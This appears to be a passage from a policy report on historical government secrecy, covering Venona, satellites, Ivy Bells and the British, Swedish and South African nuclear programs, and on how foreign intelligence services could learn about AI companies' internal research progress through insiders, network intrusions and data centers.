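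American officials outside the Army and the FBI had more trouble getting the results. *The Venona Breakthrough*, a chapter of an internal history by the National Security Agency, which inherited the project, describes how Gardner was told to put off the Navy. At a meeting in June 1947, the Army's codebreakers apparently did not mention that he was already reading parts of KGB messages. In October 1948, fourteen officers in a joint counterintelligence center, some of them from the CIA, received eleven of his reports. When the head of the center asked for more in February 1949, Clarke replied that there were no newer reports and that more were unlikely. Since a few CIA officers had seen some of the results in 1948, Moynihan's date of 1952 marks the start of the agency's regular access. Between those years, the CIA asked for every mention of the Office of Strategic Services, and the Army put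 it off too.

The Army and the FBI had reasons for caution besides the wartime infiltration of that office. In 1952 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, still wanted to limit the CIA's access because of its "loose methods" and "questionable personnel." But the two worst leaks came through people the codebreakers had let in. Weisband worked in their building, and Philby, who represented an ally, saw the translations.

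The government also arguably had reason to hide the project from the public after Moscow had discovered it. Benson and Warner call the continued secrecy "not illogical" during the Korean War, when military leaders would not have wanted to concede any codebreaking advantage, even one Moscow knew about. Philby lost his access in 1951, so the Soviets could not be sure what the analysts read after that. The analysts were still trying to identify spies in the 1970s.

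None of this explains the secrecy after October 1, 1980, when the NSA ended the project. NSA's *Venona Story* says officials had judged the material too old and too thoroughly studied to justify more work. But Robert Louis Benson, who worked in the agency's security office, offered in about 1981 to write an internal history, and the head of the section that had run the project refused. Benson (1995) recalls him saying that the matter was too sensitive. The agency did not approve the history until 1991. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who had worked with Gardner, published a limited account in a 1986 memoir, with the NSA's permission. The government released the first 49 translations in July 1995. The public's knowledge lag for the contents of the messages was therefore about 46 years, counting from Philby's arrival in Washington.

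The delay did damage at home. Prosecutors could not show the messages to a jury, so they had to find other evidence or give up. The government never tried Weisband for espionage, although he served a year in prison for contempt after failing to appear before a grand jury. It also never charged Theodore Hall, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, probably because a trial would have exposed the project. Meanwhile, Americans argued bitterly about who had been a Soviet spy, but they could not see the best evidence. Many intelligence officers had no access to it either, and Benson and Warner write that even experienced ones came to regard the spy cases of the 1940s and early 1950s as hysteria.

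### The dispute over whether Truman knew

If the Army and the FBI treated Venona as their own property, they might have kept it even from the president, as Moynihan believed they did. While he chaired the secrecy commission, he asked the FBI whether Hoover had withheld the evidence from Truman. According to *The Origins of McCarthyism* (2003), a Robert Novak column in the Washington Examiner, the agents who came to see Moynihan claimed to know little and never returned. Moynihan complained to the bureau's director, Louis Freeh, whose staff then found a binder of 36 top-secret documents.

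One of them, a memorandum dated October 18, 1949, recorded a quarrel. Admiral Earl Stone, who had just taken charge of a new agency that combined the military codebreaking services, was disturbed to learn about the Soviet messages and thought Truman and the director of the CIA should know what was in them. Clarke "vehemently disagreed." General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took Clarke's side and said he would "personally assume the responsibility" of advising the president if the contents demanded it. Moynihan concluded that nobody had ever told Truman about the decoded messages.

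The memorandum suggests that Truman had not heard about the messages by October 1949, since Stone would otherwise have had no reason to propose telling him. It also shows that General Bradley thought it was his decision whether the president should know. But Bradley left open the possibility of telling Truman later, and Truman stayed in office until January 1953, so the memorandum does not prove that he was never told.

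Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, cites other FBI documents from the same release in *U.S. Acknowledges Cold War Covert Actions*. They suggest that the White House did receive some information from the decoded messages. On October 16, 1950, an assistant director reported to Hoover that the messages had identified Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, as a Soviet source. Hoover wrote on the memorandum that it would be "swell" to send the substance to Admiral Sidney Souers, Truman's adviser on intelligence, for the president's information. In a February 1951 memorandum, the FBI confirmed that it had sent White's identification to the White House on October 17 in a "carefully paraphrased form."

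Michael Warner, the CIA's deputy historian, weighed both arguments in the CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000). He agreed that Aftergood had almost certainly established that information from Venona reached the White House. But nobody has found the message of October 17, and Warner was sure that the FBI had not described the codebreaking in it, because Hoover would not have risked his own access to the material. Souers may have guessed the source. His next private meeting with Truman was on November 4, when the president was dealing with Chinese troops in Korea, an election three days away and an attempt on his life on November 1. Warner thought Souers probably did not trouble Truman with another vague report about White. Warner concluded that Truman was more likely to have been unaware of the messages than to have known about them and disregarded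 them.

In *Sacred Secrets* (2002), however, Jerrold and Leona Schecter argue that Clarke told Truman about the project in June 1945, that Truman thought it sounded "like a fairy story," and that Bradley took on the job of keeping him informed in February 1948. The *Washington Examiner* traces all of this to one witness, Oliver Kirby, who had helped run the Army's Soviet section and admitted that he had never spoken to Truman himself. White House records confirm that Clarke and Truman met on June 4, 1945, but not what they discussed.

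Kirby's version of that meeting also conflicts with NSA's public history. Kirby has Clarke telling Truman that the messages had revealed a huge Soviet spying operation, but according to NSA, nobody could read any part of a KGB message, or even recognize one as the KGB's, until 1946. In 1945, Clarke could have told Truman that the Army was trying to break Soviet codes, but not that it had uncovered spies by reading the messages.

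Warner's conclusion fits the documents best, although an unrecorded conversation could still prove it wrong. The paraphrased message may have mattered less than either side assumes, because Hoover had been sending the White House accusations against White since 1945 and Truman had dismissed them. Truman might have believed this one if he had known it came from the Soviets' own telegrams, but the FBI almost certainly left that out, so he could have received the accusation without the only good reason to believe it.

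The dispute also affects how much of the secrecy possession can explain. If Bradley kept Truman fully informed, the Army's refusals to the Navy and the CIA look more like ordinary compartmentation. If he did not, a few officers were withholding the project from the president, who had the best claim to know about it, while Philby was reporting on it to Moscow.

### The value of not confirming

Governments often refuse to confirm a program even after newspapers have described it, partly because a rival's knowledge may be incomplete. Its spies may have sent a report that its leaders doubt, or it may know that a program exists without knowing how well it works. An official admission settles some of these doubts without any effort by the rival. It can also force the rival's leaders to respond to something they had been willing to ignore. Admitting a program may also have legal effects. Winter-Levy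 cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law.

American reconnaissance satellites show both the strength of this reasoning and how it weakens over time. In August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, the United States recovered its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory. Soviet officials knew about such satellites and argued at the United Nations that spying from space was illegal. They dropped that argument in 1963, by which time they had their own. Washington still would not say publicly that it photographed other countries from orbit. Eisenhower's public admission of the U-2 flights had helped wreck a summit, and American officials did not want to give Moscow another public insult to answer. Silence also spared neutral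 and allied governments from having to say whether they objected.

By 1972 the United States had much less reason to fear a Soviet reaction. In that year's arms control agreements, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of checking compliance, a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. Moscow had accepted satellite reconnaissance in a treaty, but Washington still had not officially confirmed it to American citizens. President Jimmy Carter acknowledged the satellites on October 1, 1978, when he was negotiating another arms treaty and needed Americans to believe that the government could detect cheating. No crisis with Moscow followed, which counts against the claim that the denials were still necessary, at least in their last few years.

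The government did have good reason to hide how the KH-11 satellite worked. First launched in 1976, it sent its pictures down by radio instead of dropping capsules of film as earlier satellites had. The Soviets apparently did not realize that it was taking photographs until William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, sold them its manual in 1978 for $3,000. But the government could hide such details without denying that the United States had satellites at all. By 1978 the new intelligence committees were also reviewing the secret satellite budget, so officials could inform legislators without confirming anything to Moscow.

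A sharper argument over confirmation arose in 1986, about an operation called Ivy Bells. In the early 1970s, American submarines had placed a recording device on a Soviet military cable at the bottom of the Sea of Okhotsk. Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, sold the secret to the Soviets in 1980, and they later removed the device. The FBI arrested him in November 1985. The *Washington Post* had already learned about the operation, and its editor, Ben Bradlee, thought that the paper could hardly betray the secret when the Soviets had already bought it and had the device.

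The administration disagreed and spent months urging the paper not to publish. CIA director William Casey warned Bradlee that he might face prosecution under a 1950 law on communications intelligence. President Reagan telephoned Katharine Graham, the head of the paper's parent company. On May 19, as Pelton's trial was about to begin, NBC broadcast the operation's name and a short description of it. The *Post* published its own story two days later, without technical details. The government did not prosecute NBC or the *Post*.

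Bradlee was right that the Soviet government knew about this tap. The best reply is that it might not have known about others. A newspaper story could prompt Soviet commanders to search other cables, and could alert countries that had never thought to guard theirs. The journalists Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew later reported that the Navy had another tap in the Barents Sea, which Pelton had not given away. If so, officials had a real secret to protect, though Soviet commanders had already pulled one device off the seabed and had reason to suspect there were others.

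The argument for secrecy therefore depends on what harm official confirmation would add. Officials have a case if they can name another operation that confirmation would put at risk, or a response that the rival would feel obliged to make. Repeating that the subject is classified is not enough when the rival already has full proof.

### Hiding a program from opponents at home

Scholars of secrecy long assumed that elected leaders hide military action mostly because the public would oppose it. Officials rarely give this motive when they explain their secrecy, so the best evidence comes from papers they did not expect outsiders to read. One example is Eisenhower's private worry about losing the confidence of "our own people" over the U-2, and the FBI's file on Venona contains a clearer one.

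In a 1956 passage that Aftergood quotes, an FBI official considered what would happen if the public learned of the decoded messages. Disclosure in an election year would put the bureau "right in the middle of a violent political war." Republicans would use the messages to show how far Soviet agents had penetrated the government under Democratic presidents, and Democrats would accuse the FBI of having withheld the information from the proper officials at the time. The passage does not mention any harm from the Soviet Union.

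The official's fear was reasonable. Senator Joseph McCarthy had spent the early 1950s accusing federal employees of disloyalty on flimsy evidence, and the messages would have given both parties new material. But domestic overseers exist to ask questions such as whether the FBI had kept information from the proper officials. An agency cannot fairly treat the risk of being asked as a reason for secrecy.

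Officials seldom leave a memorandum as frank as this one. Without one, the most useful evidence of their motive is whether they also refused to tell legislators who had clearance or whom they could have briefed in confidence. A closed briefing does not reveal a fact to the public or confirm it to a rival, so officials who want only to limit a war or avoid confirmation can usually brief legislators and stay silent in public. If they refuse to tell legislators too, they are probably protecting an agency's control or avoiding people who might object.

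| Explanation | Does it justify refusing a closed briefing? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting a war | Rarely, unless the legislators would themselves press for retaliation | Silence continues long after the danger of a wider war has passed |
| Possession by an agency | No, but an agency guarding its control would refuse anyway | The agency shares the secret readily with other officials who need it |
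| Not confirming | Rarely, since the rival learns nothing unless a legislator leaks | The rival has full proof, and officials can name no further harm |
| Avoiding opposition or embarrassment | No, but officials with this motive would refuse likely critics | Officials brief known critics fully, while they can still affect the program |

Which legislators officials tell matters as much as how many. They told five members of Congress about the bombing of Cambodia but sent a Senate committee false records, so briefing a few sympathetic members does not rule out that officials were avoiding critics. According to NSA's internal history, Clarke and Kirby briefed at least one member of Congress and the publishers of two important newspapers on Venona, although Clarke kept the Navy and the CIA at a distance. Fear of leaks cannot easily explain why newspaper publishers could know something that the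 CIA could not. It looks much more like the agency was deciding for itself who should share its secret.

A refusal still doesn't prove a bad motive. Each additional person who is told could leak the secret, and officials may sincerely believe that the risk is too great, as Roosevelt's did during the war against Germany. Knowing whom else they trusted with the secret helps distinguish that fear from a wish to avoid critics. Officials who tell foreign middlemen or friendly publishers, but not a legislator who has asked the right question, have already accepted the risk of a leak.

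## How general the pattern is: other countries and contrary cases

Nearly all the programs described so far were American, partly because the US government has opened more of its old files than most governments have, and Congress has held more public inquiries. Britain, Sweden and South Africa also hid military programs from their parliaments while the Soviet Union had ways to learn of them. What Moscow learned, and when, is clear only in the South African case.

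### Britain's bomb, 1947–1948

On January 8, 1947, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided that Britain would develop an atomic bomb. They met as a special committee, GEN 163, which never met again, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), an article by a UK government historian. Attlee already had a regular committee on atomic matters, but in October 1946 two of its members, Chancellor of the Exchequer Hugh Dalton and trade minister Stafford Cripps, had argued that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a plant to produce bomb-grade uranium. A chronology from the British Academy shows that neither man was in the group that met in January. Even William Penney, the physicist who would lead the work, did not hear of the decision until May.

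Parliament was first told 16 months after the decision, on May 12, 1948, when the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, mentioned in passing to the House of Commons that atomic weapons were among those under development. Nuclear Weapon Archive calls this first public disclosure an "oblique reference." Members already had some reason to suspect a bomb, because Winston Churchill had told them in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make one, and nobody had challenged him. The decision was therefore only partly secret, but the spending was much better hidden. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the bomb without Parliament noticing.

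The Soviet Union had a spy close to the work, Klaus Fuchs. He had passed on the plutonium bomb's design from Los Alamos and now headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center. Penney consulted him about the weapon. Fuchs resumed meetings with a Soviet officer in London in September 1947. In his confession, reproduced in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he recalled growing worried at Harwell about what he was giving away and said he "began to sift it," though he could not say exactly when or how. He last handed over information in February or March 1949.

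If Fuchs reported the British bomb at that first London meeting, Parliament learned of it about seven months after Moscow did, but if he held the news back, Parliament may have known first. Either way, the Soviet Union knew roughly how the British bomb would work before Attlee decided to build it. Penney's team began by writing down the features of the American implosion bomb, which Fuchs had described to Moscow in 1945.

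### Sweden's neutrality and its Western contacts

Sweden stayed out of NATO and declared that it would try to remain neutral in a war. In 1959 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told Parliament that this policy ruled out preparing or even discussing military cooperation with members of a great-power alliance. A government inquiry later found that he had deliberately given a false picture. In *Had there been a war* (1994), the Commission on Neutrality Policy described what Sweden had done between 1949 and 1969 to make Western help possible if the Soviet Union attacked.

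The armed forces had chosen about thirty officers for wartime liaison, some of whom would go to Western headquarters. The military also set up radio links with Denmark and Norway, both NATO members, and a secure telex line to the US Air Force in West Germany. It lengthened a few runways near the east coast, most plausibly so that damaged Western bombers could land there when returning from the Soviet Union. In 1951 the defence minister had given the British a memorandum on Sweden's forces and war planning. The commission found no joint war plans and no Western promise to defend Sweden, so the country was not a secret member of NATO. But the government had held talks and made preparations of the kind Erlander said it had ruled out.

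The commission thought that only a small group of senior officers knew the full extent of this, and that most cabinet members probably did not. Some legislators knew part of it. In the spring of 1953 the military command told the leaders of the non-socialist parties that Western help in a major war would consist mainly of strategic bombing. A defence committee with members from the four largest parties later worked from a secret memorandum on how to encourage such help, but its published report did not mention the subject. Parliament as a whole and the public got an official account in February 1994, after several years of argument in the press and among scholars.

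Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel, was well placed to tell Moscow much earlier. He spied for Soviet military intelligence from about 1948 until his arrest in June 1963, and was the Swedish air attaché in Washington for five of those years. Alexander Mull's *Notes on the Wennerström Case*, a study of his testimony written for intelligence officers, describes how he photographed a Swedish defense analysis early in his spying. The document apparently came from the failed talks on a Scandinavian defense union. Expert studies for those talks had concluded that the three countries could not hold out for long against a Soviet attack without Western help. If he photographed one of these studies, Moscow knew the reasoning behind the Swedish preparations almost from the start.

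The claims about what else he passed on are hard to check. Nikolai Poroskov (2015), in *The GRU's "Viking" Spy in NATO*, writes that Soviet intelligence knew about the Swedish army's contacts with NATO staffs. It also knew, he writes, the real purpose of a Swedish plane that a Soviet fighter shot down over the Baltic in 1952, which Sweden said was on a training flight. Poroskov is a retired officer of the same service and relies on one of Wennerström's former handlers, who had an interest in making his agent look important. In *Ag W II, Wennerströmsarkivet på Krigsarkivet* (2010), a set of notes from the case files, Wennerström says other Soviet agents had reported that Sweden's supreme commander visited the United States in civilian clothes, met American intelligence officers and saw secret nuclear weapons plants.

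Other evidence suggests that Wennerström told Moscow less about these contacts. His recruiter had assured him that nobody would press him for information about Sweden, and told him to concentrate on NATO's war plans. He may not have known about the Swedish preparations either, since they were so secret that many officers picked for liaison duty did not know about their own assignments. Two retired generals who reviewed the investigation files on the commission's behalf found little relevant to its questions.

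The commission could not determine from Soviet records what Moscow knew. It saw some Foreign Ministry files in Moscow but had no access to the archives of the president or the security ministry. It judged that Moscow "in all likelihood" suspected cooperation. A later inquiry, *Hotet från öst* (2002), found a letter from May 1970 in which a Soviet deputy defense minister remarked on Sweden's broad and one-sided military contacts with the West. But the letter was about exchange visits, and he could have been describing public contacts.

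Sweden had a real reason to hide the preparations from Moscow. The commission thought that a Soviet government certain of them might have been less willing to respect Swedish territory, although it might also have been more afraid to attack. But Swedish governments also had reasons to hide them from Swedes. Michael Fredholm, who has written on Swedish intelligence, says that secret agreements with the United States had firmly established the relationship by 1952, and he attributes the public silence to domestic politics. The commission had left a detailed study of intelligence outside its task, so part of the story came out later. The Local's *Cold War treaty confirms Sweden was not neutral* (2013) reported on a 1954 intelligence agreement almost sixty years after Sweden signed it.

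### South Africa's bomb, 1977–1993

On July 30, 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Nine days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned the British prime minister, James Callaghan, about it in a letter. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the Americans seem to have had similar pictures but did not tell Britain until after Brezhnev's letter. An American official quoted by the Nuclear Museum was "99 percent certain" that the site was for an atomic test. Under international pressure, South Africa cancelled the test and closed the site.

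The Soviet Union made South Africa's program public, although it had kept quiet about the U-2. It had no confrontation with South Africa to keep from escalating and no failure of its own to hide, and exposure embarrassed the Western governments that traded with Pretoria. The accusation appeared in newspapers around the world that August, so South Africans could suspect the program from then on, although their government denied it.

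President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament on March 24, 1993, that South Africa had built six nuclear devices. He had already had them dismantled, so Parliament could no longer decide whether to keep them. The African National Congress, the main opposition movement, had stepped up its efforts to uncover the program in late 1992, and the press had taken up the charges. De Klerk acknowledged this pressure in his speech, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Most South Africans had no vote for that Parliament, because the black majority could not vote in a national election until 1994.

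Parliament officially learned the program's purpose about 15 years and 8 months after the Soviet Union did, but the Soviets knew only part of the story. In 1977 South Africa had built one device and had no highly enriched uranium to put in it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Its engineers planned to test the mechanism with a core that could not explode. A satellite picture of two shafts could show what the site was for, but not how far the engineers had got or how many bombs they would build later.

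### General Ogarkov's request

A story from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, suggests that a rival can also know more about a dictatorship's weapons than some of its own senior officials do. At a formal session, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, mixed up the American Minuteman and the much bigger Soviet SS-9 and could not say which was larger. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the delegation's senior officer, broke in to correct him and afterwards asked an American delegate to stop being so specific about Soviet weapons, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues."

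The quotation comes from *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (1974), a magazine article by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who was not a member of the delegation. Allison does not name the American who heard the request. His title refers to *Cold Dawn*, a 1973 history of the talks by the journalist John Newhouse, which made the story famous. Books and articles that repeat the story usually trace back to Newhouse, so most are not independent evidence for it. The exact words are doubtful because they passed from a private conversation through at least one American before reaching print.

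The situation in the story is easier to believe than its wording. In conference transcripts published by the National Security Archive, a Soviet participant recalls that none of his country's diplomats, including its top ambassadors, knew its military doctrine. Elsewhere in the archive's transcripts, a participant says the military did not always tell Soviet negotiators the whole story, though he acknowledges that the officers at the talks may not have known it themselves. These are memories from years later, and diplomats had reason to blame the generals for past failures. They still support the main point that the American delegation, with its satellite photographs, could know more about some Soviet weapons than the Soviet officials negotiating limits on them.

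### Secrets that the rival did not learn

Some secret programs were hidden from the adversary as well as the public. In the Second World War, British codebreakers read large numbers of messages that Germany had encrypted on its Enigma machines, building on methods that Polish mathematicians gave them in 1939. German officers investigated several times after suspicious losses, especially of submarines, but each time they decided that the cipher was sound and blamed spies, radar or direction finding. The British public learned of the codebreaking in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*, although books in Polish and French had told parts of the story earlier. During the war, Germany knew no more about the codebreaking than the British public did, just as it knew no more about the atomic bomb than the American public did.

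Britain's breaking of Enigma fits the pattern if the rival is the Soviet Union rather than Germany. Britain gave its Soviet ally some of the intelligence but disguised its source. John Cairncross, who had leaked the British report on the uranium bomb in 1941, worked at the codebreaking center at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and passed decoded German messages to Moscow. The British public learned of the codebreaking some thirty years after Soviet intelligence did. A program can therefore stay secret from one foreign state while another knows about it long before the public does.

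Stuxnet, a computer program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a later contrary case because Iran's government learned its purpose at about the same time as anyone who followed the published research on it. The code changed the centrifuges' speed while sending normal readings to the control room, and Iranian engineers blamed bad parts or their own mistakes. A security company in Belarus found the code in June 2010, and by November outside researchers had published an explanation of what it did. In 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had developed it in an operation that began under George W. Bush in 2006.

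Some legislators may have known about the sabotage campaign years before Iran did. In July 2008 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New Yorker* that Bush had signed a finding for covert action against Iran, aimed partly at its nuclear program, and that congressional leaders had been informed. Hersh did not mention a computer attack, so it is unclear whether those leaders knew about the code. The wartime atomic bomb is a firmer example of legislators knowing first, since seven members of Congress learned of it while Germany apparently did not.

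### Why the known cases may mislead

Nobody has a complete list of secret programs, so nobody can count how often a rival knew first. Historians can study only the programs that came to light, and many came to light because something went wrong. A shootdown, a captured spy or a false statement to a committee produces hearings and documents. If officials brief a committee properly and the rival never finds out, there is no scandal, and the file may stay closed for decades. As a result, programs known to a rival but hidden from the public and legislature look more common than they are.

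Retelling adds to the effect. Authors repeat the accounts of Stalin's calm at Potsdam and Ogarkov's request because a secret known to the wrong person makes a good story. A senator who was briefed on time and raised sensible objections would interest far fewer readers. Former spies and their handlers also have a motive to exaggerate, since their reputations depend on how much they learned.

Closed archives can cause error in the opposite direction. A rival that has discovered a secret usually hides its knowledge to protect its source. Historians know about Wennerström because Sweden caught him. If another officer did the same work and was never caught, his reports may still be in Moscow, and the program he betrayed may look like a well-kept secret. The cases in this report were also chosen because they bear on the question, so the number with positive lags can't be used to estimate how common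 such lags are. The cases are more useful for comparing the circumstances in which a rival learned the secret first.

### When the rival gets ahead

The table gives lags for knowing what a program was for, with positive figures where the rival knew first.

| Program | Rival and its source | Legislators told in confidence | Legislature as a whole and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Soviet Union, from spies | About +2 years | More than +3 years |
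| U-2 flights | Soviet Union, from radar | About −4 months for the first two senators | +3 years 10 months |
| Bombing of Cambodia | North Vietnam, as the target | A few months at most | About +4 years 4 months to official confirmation |
| British atomic bomb | Soviet Union, possibly from Fuchs | None known | About +7 months if Fuchs reported it at once |
| Swedish preparations with the West | Soviet Union, possibly from Wennerström | Party leaders knew part by 1953, lag unknown | At least +30 years if he reported them |
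| South African bomb | Soviet Union, from a satellite | None known | About +15 years 8 months to official confirmation |
| Enigma codebreaking | Germany, which did not learn of it during the war | None known | No positive lag |
| Stuxnet | Iran, from published research | Possibly negative | About zero |

A rival often learns of a secret program before the public and legislature do because it has a spy with ordinary access to the work or can see the activity from outside, such as a plane on radar or a shaft in a desert. Being the target of a program reveals it only if the target can tell what is happening. B-52 raids were unmistakable to North Vietnam, but German commanders and Iranian engineers spent years attributing the effects of secret programs to other causes.

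The lag between foreign and domestic knowledge also depends on whom officials choose to tell at home, and when. Two senators heard about the U-2 in advance, so when Soviet radar detected it, Moscow was ahead only of the people the CIA had chosen not to tell. A government cannot be sure of keeping out spies or hiding from satellites, but it can decide to brief legislators before a program starts.

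The longest lags in the table ended only when politics changed. Sweden appointed its commission after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and de Klerk spoke while white rule was ending and the ANC was likely to inherit the files. In both countries, the rival's knowledge had done little to make the government disclose the secret sooner.

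## What foreign intelligence services can learn about AI companies' internal progress

In the historical cases, a rival usually learned of a program before the public did because it had a spy with ordinary access to the work or could see the activity from outside. Radar crews could track a U-2, but when a company uses an unreleased AI model to help build the next one, outsiders can see only its data centers, which look much the same whatever runs inside them. A rival that wants to know how AI is speeding up a company's research therefore depends mostly on human sources and stolen records.

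The purpose of AI acceleration is no secret, since any company would like its research to go faster. Its existence, size and method could still be secret, though its existence is already public at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its size means how much faster the research is going and how capable the unreleased models are. Its method includes the code, the training techniques and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it.

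Foreign intelligence services can learn how much progress an AI company has made more easily than they can learn how it made that progress. To copy a model, a rival needs a very large file or a great many documents, but one remark at a planning meeting could reveal that research is going twice as fast as it did a year ago. The table shows what each intelligence channel could yield if it worked.

| Channel | That acceleration exists | How large it is | How it works |
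|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited or departing staff | Yes | Yes, if they work close to the research | In part |
| Network intrusion | Yes | Yes, from internal messages and records | Yes, if it reaches code or weights |
| Suppliers and data centers | Weak hints | Total computing power, but not its use | Little |
| Mass querying of public models | No | Only how capable released models are | Little |

### Recruited and departing staff

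An employee committed the clearest proven theft from an American AI company. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that Ding took more than two thousand pages in 2022 and 2023, including information on how Google ran its AI data centers. Ding had boasted in a Chinese chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

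Those papers concerned method, so they could have helped someone build a data center in China but would have revealed little about the share of Google's research that AI systems were doing, which was far smaller in 2023 than it is today. The verdict also does not show that Beijing received them, because economic espionage is theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, and prosecutors do not have to prove delivery. Mahmood says that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers prompted the thefts. Feith says in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, that Ding was secretly building a business in China, and both accounts may be true.

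An employee can reveal the pace of research without taking any documents. Staff at AI companies often change jobs, and someone who has just left a research team knows how long its experiments took and which tasks it had handed to AI. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that the Chinese government had tempted or coerced AI researchers into moving to China. He gave no example of a researcher who had described a company's internal progress. A former employee's knowledge goes out of date, and it does so fastest when research is speeding up.

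Mahmood considers the workforce's origins a danger in themselves. He cites an estimate that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and says that Chinese law leaves them little choice but to help China's intelligence services. But the estimate only shows where people studied. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that John Yang of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice asked legislators at a June 2026 House hearing to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer." Native-born Americans have also spied for foreign governments, including two of the Soviet sources at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were born in New York.

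An unproven case bears more directly on the pace of research. On October 9, 2026, federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the complaint, as summarized in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings there often covered the company's unpublished technical progress and its dealings with the government. A recording of such a meeting could reveal more about acceleration than all of Ding's papers. But the device's contents were encrypted, and prosecutors have not publicly shown that anyone else heard them.

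Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting conversations, not with espionage, and so far nobody has established that the case involved foreign espionage. They also allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). In late October investigators were considering an economic espionage charge but had not filed one, and EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported no completed transfer of information. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported that the engineer was free on bond by late November and that his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case. Prosecutors then asked a judge to return the engineer to custody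 because of his Saudi ties, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

### Network intrusion

The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. According to the newspaper, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public. They did not inform the FBI either, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

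The public therefore learned of the breach more than a year after OpenAI's staff did. If the executives were wrong about the intruder, a foreign state could have read OpenAI researchers' messages to each other before the public knew about the breach. No public evidence suggests that the executives were wrong, but without a police investigation the public had only the company's judgment to rely on.

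A better-documented intrusion came in October 2026. Cathedral, an American cybersecurity startup, said its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems through business software made by other companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral said it could reach data including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and staff messages.

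Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with its Claude models, and had earlier tried for several days to breach Anthropic's own software without success. Cathedral was taking part in a program that pays researchers for finding weaknesses, but Anthropic accused it of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

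If Anthropic is right, the intruders learned almost nothing about how its models work. But a rival could judge whether AI progress was speeding up without the code or the weights. Staff messages and meeting transcripts might show how fast a project was moving, and personnel records could help a rival count the researchers. It is unclear from Yildirim's account whether any of the material dealt with research.

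Both companies had a stake in how the intrusion was presented. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic needs its customers to trust it with their data. The intrusion proves that outsiders could get in but doesn't show whether a foreign service had. An unnamed senior Trump administration official worried that Chinese hackers might exploit similar weaknesses.

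Foreign hackers have tried to break into AI companies. Mahmood cites a 2024 report in which OpenAI described a Chinese cyber-espionage group sending deceptive emails to its employees. The emails are evidence of interest in the company, but not of a successful theft.

AI acceleration could make intrusion more rewarding. Lohn points out that stolen blueprints are of limited use without the experience of the engineers who work from them. Companies are now recording much of that experience digitally so that AI agents can use it, and a thief could copy those records too. A company that hands its experiments to AI agents may also keep a detailed record of what the agents tried and how long it took. A rival with that record could measure the acceleration about as well as the company's own managers could.

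A foreign intelligence service would learn less from stolen weights about how fast a company is improving. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so if China wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it." A foreign laboratory with the weights could test that model thoroughly, but to measure the company's rate of progress it would also need a later model or records of how the company had built the first.

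### Suppliers and data centers

A large AI data center is hard to hide. Feith says one can draw 300 megawatts of electricity, and increasingly a gigawatt or more. Utilities, builders and equipment makers know something about its size, and a satellite can photograph it. A rival can use these facts to estimate how much computing power a company has, which limits how many experiments the company can run.

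However, computing power is a poor measure of acceleration, because a company can use the same chips to run experiments, train a new model or answer customers' questions. Only the company knows how it divides them. An outside rival is in much the same position as the Soviet analysts who saw South Africa's test shafts in 1977.

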